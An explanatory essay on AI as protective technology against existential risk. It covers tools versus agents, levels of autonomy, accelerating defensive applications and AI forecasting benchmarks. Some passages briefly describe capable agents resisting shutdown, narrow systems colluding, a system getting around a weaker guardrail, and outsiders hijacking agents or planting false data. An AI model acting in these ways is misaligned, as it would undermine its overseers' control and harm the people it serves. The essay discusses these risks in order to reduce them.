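# Using AI to reduce existential risk: tools and autonomous agents

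## Existential risk, and what makes an AI system a tool or an agent

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are common examples, and many researchers add artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems might also help people lower these risks, for instance by spotting an outbreak early or finding software flaws before an attacker does. A use of AI for this purpose is a protective application. Evaluating one means asking whether it lowers the risk and whether the system must act on its own to do so. A system that acts on its own may itself be dangerous, so protective applications that need less independence have an advantage.

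The definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) counted any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction alone would make a poor definition. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, and that the catastrophe lies in dying out early. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would also qualify, even though humanity would survive.

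*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's population and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, but societies recovered from both. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be existential only if recovery never came, and the paper cites an analysis that puts the probability of such a collapse extremely low. Prevention may still deserve substantial effort, because on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, as Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so evidence that an AI system helps to prevent one must come from smaller disasters and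 from tests.

Grey and Segerie divide the risks from AI itself into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. In misuse, people deliberately use a system to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen. In misalignment, a system pursues outcomes its developers did not want. Systemic risks build up across society, as when power gradually concentrates in a few hands even though no single system malfunctions. Real cases would often mix these causes.

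Misalignment is the main reason to ask whether a protective system needs to act on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ties the worst scenarios to systems that plan and act for themselves. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains control of its surroundings, so a capable agent might resist shutdown whatever goal its developers gave it. If that is right, an agent assigned to prevent pandemics could lower one existential risk and raise another.

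### Reporting a plan and carrying it out

The distinction between tool and agent comes from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was criticising the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on how to give a very capable AI system safe goals. The relevant passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes each kind of system as a procedure with two steps:

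1. Both systems calculate, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P.
2. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user: what A is, what A would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also give high values of P. The agent executes A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route changes the settings and looks at another. If a programmer connected the same calculation to the steering of a driverless car, the result would be an agent. A tool in this sense also works only with the data it has. When more data would help, it reports what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it.

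Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) gives a deliberately crude example. Someone asks a very capable system to prevent human suffering, and it computes two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would print both and people would choose the cure. Armstrong then doubts his example, because a realistic plan would be a long series of obscure steps (fund this laboratory, send that email) that people could judge only through the system's summary. He rates the tool as only slightly safer than the agent. According to a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly replied to Karnofsky that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent.

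Karnofsky's case also depends on whether the code separates scoring actions from executing them. He thought, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before executing any of them. A programmer who can find the scoring step can print the scores and leave out the execution. This is easy with a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves, because it computes explicit scores. It is harder with a neural network that proposes a strong move at once, with no visible search. Bengio and colleagues describe the planning in such a network as implicit. Its owner can still display the move instead of playing it, so a person decides whether to make it. But the owner no longer gets the list of alternatives and reasons, which was much of what made the map program easy to check.

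Karnofsky later gave up one inference from the distinction. He had suspected that AI experts had good reasons not to worry about the dangers of advanced AI, and that the option of building tools was a strong candidate for such a reason. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that he dropped this view after he got to know the field better, and became an advocate of work on AI risk. The two-step definition does not depend on the view he dropped, which was about what experts believed and why.

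The older term "oracle" overlaps with "tool". As defined here, an oracle is a system, possibly very capable, whose only output is answers to questions. It may or may not have goals, so an oracle can be a tool or a goal-directed system whose builders allow it no other way to act. Karnofsky objected that writers usually pictured an oracle as an agent inside a box, or as a system with a built-in goal of answering helpfully, while the tool he described had no goals.

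### Agency as a matter of degree

Many systems fall somewhere between Google Maps and a fully autonomous machine. Bengio and colleagues therefore split agency into components, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. Intelligence is knowledge together with the ability to learn and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing, but a classifier that only learns to match its data, such as a program that labels photographs, does not. The classifier would acquire a preference if its developer artificially gave one label twice the weight of another.

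Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not goal-directed in their original form, in which they predict how human text continues. Goals can enter later. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a system for the results of its outputs, so that answers people rate highly become more frequent. Even a model without that training can serve a goal if a programmer builds a scaffold around it, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to other software. The code prompts the model to predict what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. The loop as a whole pursues the goal, even though each answer is a prediction.

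If a designer removes only a system's affordances, the system resembles a person with locked-in syndrome, who may think clearly but cannot act on the world. Real systems rarely have so few affordances. Even a model on an isolated computer can affect its operators through what they read. Bengio and colleagues observe that limiting a system to the internet restricts it very little, since the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely.

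A system without goal-directedness is something like the photograph classifier or the language model in its original form. It may know a great deal and be very useful. Its weakness is that a scaffold can reintroduce a goal, whether or not the user means to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a system of this kind called the Scientist AI, which makes predictions but has no goals of its own. They also limit its affordances, in case one of the two restrictions fails.

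A narrow agent lacks broad intelligence but pursues a goal and acts on the world within one field, such as driving a car or operating laboratory robots for drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate such agents safely if their capabilities are limited enough. They do not claim that the risk disappears, and they mention that several narrow systems could collude.

Their central claim is that a dangerous loss of human control requires all of these components, so removing any one would prevent most forms of it. They argue for this conceptually and do not test systems that lack a component. The claim covers only loss of control. Misuse requires less of the system, because a person with harmful aims supplies the goal and takes the actions, and the system needs to provide only knowledge, such as the design of a weapon.

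For that reason Bengio and colleagues would place a guardrail even around a system that only answers questions. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action or answer would cause serious harm, and blocks it if that probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it would block an answer whose estimated probability was 1 in 200. They add the demanding condition that the guardrail be at least as capable as the system it checks, because otherwise the system could find a way around it.

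### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving each step. It depends on both the system's abilities and how people set it up, so the same model can run with very little autonomy or a great deal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades autonomy by how much the model's output, rather than human-written code, determines what a program does.

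| Level | What the model's output determines | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the course of the program | Everything |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which prepared function runs, and with what inputs | Which functions are on offer |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
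| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | Nothing in the program's operation |

A system's position on this scale does not determine its affordances, meaning what it is able to affect. A router is near the bottom of the scale, but one that chooses between "launch" and "do not launch" would be far more dangerous than a program that writes and runs its own code on a sealed computer. A system's risk depends on both its affordances and how much it does unsupervised.

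To make their case against the top level of autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face gathered statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted these under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy affects each. An error in one step of a long task carries into the next, and individually safe operations can be harmful in combination. An agent with the same access as a human user can delete files or spend money without setting off a warning, and an outsider may be able to hijack it. They conclude that risks to people grow with autonomy, and they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They think systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

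This method identifies foreseeable harms. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often those harms occur or compare them with measured benefits, so the work cannot establish the level of autonomy at which harms outweigh benefits. Their review lists benefits that increase with autonomy, including assistance to users and efficiency, so "no clear benefit" seems too strong. The boundary of the top level is also uncertain. In one place they define full autonomy as writing and executing code beyond predefined constraints, but their table of levels requires only that the model creates and executes new code, which a program could do in a sealed environment with a person checking every result. Supporters of full autonomy argue that machines could compensate for human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, which restates their position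 without answering the point about human error.

Their historical example is more convincing. Computers once falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America. (Mitchell and colleagues date the incident to 1980, but the news report they cite concerns a 1979 scare.) Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Two safeguards worked together, the authority to wait and a second source of information. The authority to wait would have been much less useful without the second source.

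### An outbreak-warning system at four degrees of autonomy

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a city's health agency runs a system that monitors emergency-room records, pharmacy sales and traces of viruses in sewage. One night the system detects the possible start of an outbreak. Assume 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, so a delay of t days multiplies infections by 2^(t/3). The delays below are also assumptions, and only the comparison between them matters.

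At the lowest degree of autonomy, the system only reports the signal. Epidemiologists check it, work out the options and present them to officials, who decide. If this takes six days, 100 infections have become 400. The system may miss the cluster, or no one may read its report. A false alarm wastes some staff time.

If the system also ranks possible responses and estimates what each would achieve, officials might decide within three days, at 200 infections. This is a tool in Karnofsky's full sense. People still decide, but now the parameter used for the ranking can be wrong. A ranking by infections avoided will put the harshest quarantine first, however much it damages people's livelihoods, and officials may never learn of a harm that the summary leaves out. Another hazard is that people are more inclined to misplace their trust in a system that is right most of the time, as Mitchell and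 colleagues note.

The next step is an agent that acts after approval. It drafts orders to hospitals and laboratories and sends them once the official on duty agrees. Suppose approval takes 12 hours, which means about 112 infections. The official makes the decision, but may have to do so at three in the morning with only the system's account to go on, and may start approving out of habit after a hundred sound proposals. The system can now also make mistakes in execution, such as sending an order to the wrong hospital.

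Finally, the system may act alone within minutes, while infections still stand at 100. People set its goal and limits beforehand but make no decision about this particular outbreak. In this example, acting alone avoids 300 infections compared with the bare report, and acting after approval avoids 288. The difference is small because the 12-hour wait for approval is short compared with the three days in which infections double. But if a computer worm doubled its victims every hour, approval would come far too late, because a 12-hour delay would multiply the number of victims by 4,096.

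A system that acts alone responds faster, but it also turns false alarms directly into closed markets and quarantined districts. Suppose a real outbreak begins on one day in 1,000, and the system raises an alarm on 99 per cent of those days and on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days it raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten in every eleven closures are mistakes. A second test with the same error rates, independent of the first, would leave roughly 98 true alarms and 10 false ones. Comparing warning systems gave similar protection in the missile scare. The second test could be automated if its errors really were independent of the first's. A person may still notice something neither test was designed to detect, for instance that a hospital held an emergency drill that night and its records are full of imaginary patients. Someone could also plant such records deliberately,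 and a system that acts alone would then let an outsider shut down part of a city.

One system can run at different degrees for different kinds of action. Karnofsky suggested something similar for data collection, where people could drop a step of human review after experience had shown that the system's proposals worked as intended. The health agency might let its system order extra sewage tests on its own, since a needless test costs little, but require a signature before the system closes a district. The agency would gain experience quickly with sewage tests but hardly any with closing a whole city, so it would have little basis for ever dropping the signature for city closures.

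## Speeding up protective applications before the dangers arrive

A protective application lowers a risk only if people have it in time. If software that screens DNA orders arrives a year after amateurs learn to build pathogens, suppliers go without that check for a year. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people who want to reduce existential risk should therefore speed up particular applications instead of waiting for general progress in AI to produce them. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

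### Which applications, and how to bring them forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications help people see a problem coming and judge it well. They include forecasting tools, automated fact-checking and help with philosophy, where humanity could make a catastrophic moral error without noticing. Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements they would all prefer to the present situation. They include negotiation tools, treaty verification and "structured transparency", which is monitoring that could reveal whether someone is building a weapon while keeping the rest of their activity private. Risk-targeted applications, such as automated AI safety research, information security tools and pathogen monitoring, each deal directly with one danger.

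The clusters correspond to the steps of handling any large danger, which are identifying it, agreeing on a response and carrying the response out. Other applications could also help indirectly. If hunger makes war more likely, and war makes an existential catastrophe more likely, an AI system that raises crop yields lowers existential risk. Most of the listed applications can be tools, but treaty enforcement requires an agent because the system must act to enforce a provision. Automated research may also require one because it involves long series of steps.

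Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that fashionable and profitable applications could be brought forward by weeks or a few months, and those with weak commercial incentives or that few people have thought of by many months or even years. They do not expect speed-ups of decades, because companies will build valuable products fairly soon after they become feasible. They consider even a small speed-up worthwhile while AI is improving quickly, because a tool that keeps up with the newest models may be much more capable than one that lags by months, and because a remedy might then arrive before the danger it addresses. The remedy must also arrive early enough for people to build whatever depends on it. For example, DNA suppliers need time to install a screening model before it can protect anyone.

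They propose four levers:

- **Data and evaluation.** Developers need examples and a way to score results. A project could collect records of bad decisions to train an adviser, or save researchers' working notes to train a research assistant. A good test gives developers a target and sometimes lets a system learn automatically, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself.
- **Scaffolding and post-training.** Extra code or training can make an existing model much better at one task. The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it is still worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time or helps to produce better training data.
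- **Compute allocation.** As AI systems do more research, the fields that receive the most computing power will advance fastest. Company leaders and governments who already understand the value of a protective application are more likely to give it a large share.
- **Barriers to adoption.** Sometimes the model is good enough and people still do not use it. A better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy protection may then achieve more than a better model.

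Learning algorithms and most model architectures are not on the list, because they are too general to favour one application over another. In an interview about the paper, Vaintrob repeatedly raised her worry about adoption. One solution she favoured was to improve the platforms people already use, since a new fact-checking site may attract no visitors.

The paper recommends that around 30 per cent of people in the existential risk field focus on such applications now, and it suggests that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications become important. It gives three reasons: few people work on the subject, many can contribute in parallel, and AI systems will do a growing share of all work. These reasons support expanding the area, but the figure of 30 per cent is a judgement that does not follow from them. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers adviser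 80,000 Hours, is more cautious. It calls for a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people at this stage, because the area is immature and the work could do harm. That recommendation covers decision-making tools, a narrower category than Forethought's.

### Earlier ideas about the order of inventions

The proposal applies to AI an older strategy called differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the strategy into a proposal for research funders and regulators, with low-emission energy as the model. The paper distinguishes technologies by how they reduce a risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, such as a code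 lock on a nuclear weapon. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the harm but leaves the danger unchanged. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

The strategy requires people to predict what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. One of them, Sandberg, reviews the historical record in a separate chapter in *Differential Technology Development* and shows how badly prediction can fail. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish a book on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated the book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

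The record on changing when technologies arrive is more encouraging. The price of solar modules fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total shipped, so early support made later panels cheaper. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor guides because each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget.

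Sandberg expects the strategy to work best when a remedy acts directly on the problem and builds on existing technology. For example, a powerful quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, but engineers can switch to encryption that withstands such computers before anyone builds one. He expects less success with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. This favours the narrower applications on Forethought's list, such as a program that screens DNA orders, over a system that can automate research and may have many effects.

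Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a related idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. According to the d/acc research group, he proposed it in a November 2023 blog post responding to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates it as building technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to central authorities. He distrusts central control partly because the authority can be wrong, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air. For AI, he recommends building tools today rather than highly autonomous agents.

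Vaintrob described her own project as similar in spirit, but limited to AI and more focused on the gravest risks. The two approaches could conflict over a treaty-monitoring system, which might prevent a war but also strengthen whoever controls it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that coordination tools could help a small clique hold on to power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats. Keeping builders to the defensive criteria is also difficult. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that incentives often shape culture, so a shared preference for defensive technology may not last for generations.

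### What half a year is worth

A small change in timing could matter. Suppose a threat becomes possible in year 2 and its remedy arrives in year 3. Between those dates, a catastrophe can happen at a constant rate, called the hazard, of 5 per cent a year. At all other times the hazard is zero. If the hazard is h and the window between threat and remedy lasts w years, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−hw).

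| Case | Threat arrives | Remedy arrives | Window | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | Year 2.0 | Year 3.0 | 1.0 year | 4.9% |
| Remedy comes half a year earlier | Year 2.0 | Year 2.5 | 0.5 year | 2.5% |
| The same work also hastens the threat by 0.1 year | Year 1.9 | Year 2.5 | 0.6 year | 3.0% |

If the work brings the remedy forward by r and the threat forward by s, the new window is w − r + s, which is shorter than w whenever r is greater than s. The work therefore has no net effect at r = s, whatever the hazard. In the example, the work could bring the threat forward by almost half a year without becoming harmful. Closing the window completely requires r = w + s, or 1.1 years if the threat arrives 0.1 years sooner. Speeding up the remedy further has no benefit in this model.

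The condition is stricter if the remedy removes only a fraction e of the hazard. Each year by which the remedy arrives earlier then removes eh, while each year by which the threat arrives earlier still adds the full h, so the work helps only if er is greater than s. For example, a remedy that stops 60 per cent of attacks and arrives half a year early breaks even if the threat arrives 0.3 years early.

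Work that improves AI generally might also hasten several threats while producing a remedy for only one. For example, if five threats, each with a hazard of 5 per cent, arrive 0.1 year earlier and the remedies for the other four arrive when they otherwise would have, total exposure rises by half a year. That cancels the benefit of getting the one remedy half a year earlier.

The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant, and speeding up a remedy reduces the risk more if the hazard rises over time than if it falls. Suppose the hazard rises steadily from zero to 10 per cent a year over the original window, as more people learn to use a dangerous technique. The risk in the first row of the table is still 4.9 per cent, but a remedy that arrives half a year early reduces it to 1.2 per cent. If the hazard instead starts at 10 per cent a year and falls steadily to zero, because attackers strike before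 anyone can prepare, the same speed-up reduces the risk only to 3.7 per cent.

The model leaves out uncertainty about the dates. If there is a 50% chance that the remedy would have arrived before the threat anyway, the expected benefit halves. The model also treats a remedy as working from the day it exists, although adoption may take years, and leaves out what the same money and people could have achieved elsewhere.

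### Tools that companies would build anyway

Politicians and businesses will pay for good forecasts, and companies will pay for help with complicated deals. A donor who funds such tools may only be doing what a company would have done a month later. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept much of this objection. They acknowledge that companies may already have taken the best opportunities, and that outside funding may displace commercial investment, so that development returns to its old path when the funding stops. Later AI systems may also make today's laborious work very easy to repeat.

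They reply that a market may need a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is enough if it covers the crucial period. Funders can also choose applications with few paying customers, or work that AI will take longer to automate, such as biological experiments. Rapid change in AI could still waste the effort, as happened when deep learning made earlier translation programs obsolete. They therefore prefer short-term projects and good datasets to scaffolds designed for one model, because good datasets remain useful across several generations of models.

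The reply shows that r could be greater than zero, but it does not measure r for any particular tool. If a company would have released the same tool in the same month anyway, r is zero however much good the tool does. In cybersecurity, for example, Vaintrob's interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, pointed out that the industry is very large and that people concerned with existential risk have little influence in it. Vaintrob answered that governments and biology companies invest too little in security, but added that she did not know enough about the industry. Her answer supports helping particular neglected users more than building another general security product.

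Buterin's argument about public goods offers donors a better way to choose what to fund. An open-source vaccine benefits people who never pay its developer, so the developer earns only a small part of its value. Protection against existential risk is an extreme case of this. Donors are most likely to make a difference by funding work that benefits everyone but that no single customer has a strong reason to pay for.

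### Speeding up AI in general

Money and talent that go into a protective application might also hasten dangerous AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that this risk depends on the application. A negotiation tool contributes little to the core of AI development. It might speed up dangerous systems by attracting investment to the field, or delay them by drawing talented people away from more central work. They expect the net effect to be very small. An application that automates research could have a larger effect, because methods that automate one kind of research may help to automate another.

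For such an application, they would compare the expected benefit of having it earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if people left it alone and advanced AI arrived later. They do not claim that the benefit of having it earlier is always greater, and they acknowledge that people disagree about how harmful faster AI progress would be.

Their reassurance about negotiation tools does not apply to automated safety research, which is the hardest case. This research has one of the largest possible benefits on their list, because it might make the difference between keeping and losing control of advanced AI, but it is also among the applications most likely to speed up AI in general.

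In the exposure model, if general progress brings every AI-built threat and every AI-built remedy forward by three months, the time between each threat and its remedy stays the same. Faster progress does the most harm where protection depends on slow institutions to deliver remedies such as new laws, vaccine factories and international agreements, because the threats arrive sooner but the remedies do not.

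The choice of lever also affects the spillover. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that training a system to do well on one test can improve its other abilities, and they prefer tests where this happens less. By the same reasoning, a better interface for an existing outbreak model should be safer than a scaffold that makes any model better at long tasks. They also discuss favouring safer foundations for AI, such as agents made by scaffolding a language model, whose work is easier to inspect than that of agents trained end to end. But they warn that promoting a foundation may speed up AI more than promoting a single application does.

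### Better planning tools for later agents

Another objection is that AI agents will eventually use these tools too. People worried about such agents once expected the first ones to be weak planners, which would give society time to learn from their failures. But if developers build excellent forecasting and planning tools first, a later agent could use them to be formidable from the start. This planning ability, available before there is an agent to use it, is a planning overhang. On this view, improving the tools from poor to human-level planning helps people little, since they can already plan, but greatly helps an agent that could not. The most radical version of the objection is that developers should build agents sooner and hold back the planning tools.

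In the exposure model, the overhang changes the hazard rather than the dates. If the remedy arrives half a year early, the window lasts half a year. If better planning tools then double the hazard from 5 to 10 per cent, the risk returns to 4.9 per cent, which cancels the benefit of the speed-up.

The argument is strongest for general planners that anyone can query, and weak for a program that screens DNA orders, which gives an agent almost no help with planning. It also depends on agents and planning tools being developed separately, but developers make agents by building scaffolds around language models, so an agent usually has most of the planning ability of the model it contains. Withholding a forecasting product would not remove that ability. Building agents early would deliberately create the danger, in the hope that people learn enough from weak agents before strong ones appear. A more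 modest response is to control who can use the best planning tools and to prefer safety research that also works on agents.

### Delaying the danger instead

In the exposure model, delaying a threat by half a year is worth exactly as much as bringing its remedy forward by half a year, so the choice depends on which is easier. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt usually prefer acceleration because it provokes less opposition and one group can build a useful tool without consensus. A delay can fail if a single developer refuses to stop. Sandberg adds that a beneficial technology can succeed even if most funders wrongly reject it, since one supporter may be enough. But a group that misjudges a dual-use tool can also release it alone, so acceleration is safest where the tool's effects are easy to predict.

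Sandberg's history of bans shows that delay sometimes works. Bans work best when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce, though he found no ban that was completely effective. Controls on nuclear materials have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. American limits on the export of encryption in the 1990s largely failed because computer code crosses borders easily. Advanced AI shares features with both cases, since training the largest models takes conspicuous data centres but demand for the models is immense.

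Buterin found the case for delay the most compelling criticism of his original essay. If very capable AI is only a few years away, defensive technologies may not be ready, even if people build them enthusiastically. He proposes legal liability as a milder measure. This would include liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own military.

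He treats this as a way to buy time, since he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today. A pause also has to let work on the remedy continue. If a two-year pause delays the threat in the example from year 2 to year 4 and the remedy still arrives in year 3, the window disappears. But if the remedy is itself an AI system that needs the restricted chips, it may slip to year 5, and the one-year window only moves later. A pause therefore works best alongside remedies that need little computing power, or with some computing power reserved for protective work.

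### Funding and first projects

Funders had started to act on these ideas before Forethought published its paper. 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that Entrepreneur First, a technology startup incubator, had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay. In January 2025 Buterin listed progress in open-source vaccines, indoor air quality and prediction markets, but most of this was not AI work. He also noted that the leading projects in many defensive fields were still proprietary.

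The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* was closer to the Forethought proposal. It offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, from July to October 2025, to people starting pilot projects in coordination and epistemic tools. Before the fellows began, the foundation said that such work could be decisive in averting existential risk. Twelve weeks is enough time to build a prototype, but hardly enough for a government to adopt it. The foundation had also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the Forethought paper, so its funding of the area is not an independent endorsement of the paper's argument.

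Forethought has since published design sketches for several tools, including negotiation assistance and technology that lets parties check an agreement without exposing private information. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* claims that many tools for better reasoning are possible with current AI, though Elicit sells an AI research assistant and so has a commercial interest in that view. If the claim is correct, better models are not the main thing missing, and funders should concentrate on data, testing and adoption.

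To find out whether stipends, startups and designs shorten an exposure window, a funder would need to record when an agency or laboratory began to rely on a subsidised tool, and compare that date with the progress of similar unsubsidised tools. Forecasting would be a convenient place to start, because forecasts are easy to score once the events have happened.

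## Forecasting and advice for people who make decisions

An AI forecaster takes a question that will have a definite answer, such as whether a virus will reach a certain country by March, and returns a probability. Older statistical models calculate the probability from tables of past data. Newer systems use language models that read news and reports, so they can also handle questions for which nobody has a suitable table.

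### How an AI forecaster works

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works in four steps:

1. Several copies of a language model research the question separately. Each copy writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose the next query.
2. Each copy reasons from its evidence to a probability.
3. A supervising model compares the copies' reasoning, runs more searches where they disagree, and gives a single probability.
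4. A formula adjusts that probability to correct a known bias.

The system uses a supervisor because single runs were unstable. A run might miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events happen). Averaging many runs helped a lot. But when Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than the plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. It did better when they told it to look for disagreements and check the facts behind them.

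The last step improves calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 0.5, for example 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. They correct this with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89 per cent (odds of 4^1.5, or 8, to 1). A forecast of 20 per cent becomes 11 per cent, and 50 per cent stays the same. The constant has to be fitted to the same system's past forecasts, since not all systems err in the same direction. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the models tested were overconfident, which a constant above 1 would make worse.

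Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For one forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average of these squared errors. Suppose a system gives 90 per cent to a ceasefire, 20 per cent to an election upset and 60 per cent to an export ban, and only the ceasefire happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, so the score is about 0.137. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

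The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p equals q.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is the main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it as a continuing test, with 500 questions in each round. Half the questions are made by applying templates to databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts, and half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Entrants answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so no model can have read them during training.

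In October 2025, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of the best AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that they had a Brier score of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

The gap had largely closed by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

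The superforecasters in this comparison answered once, in July 2024, and the newest systems answered different questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but this is a fair objection to the claim that AI has matched the best that people can do. The objection matters less to a health ministry that has no team of superforecasters to consult.

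Another problem is that entrants can see the market price, the probability that traders or users on the source platform have already reached. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, calculates that repeating this price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The Institute's simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Questions about existential risk rarely have an active market, so a system that depends on prices would forecast them much less well.

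Good search can replace some of that information. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.085 without seeing prices, against 0.096 for the price alone. This was a backtest, meaning that the events had already happened, so the search results could include information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 per cent of the results did. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy markets, their system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106. Combining the two beat the market alone, so the system picked up something that traders had missed.

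In each season of Metaculus's FutureEval tournament, AI entries ("bots") and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions about future events, and the organisers hide the professionals' answers from the bots. The comparison therefore avoids both the old human baseline and the backtest. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the ten best of 173 bots with ten professionals on 99 shared questions. In the scores below, zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the professionals did better.

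| Season | Score of the bot team | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

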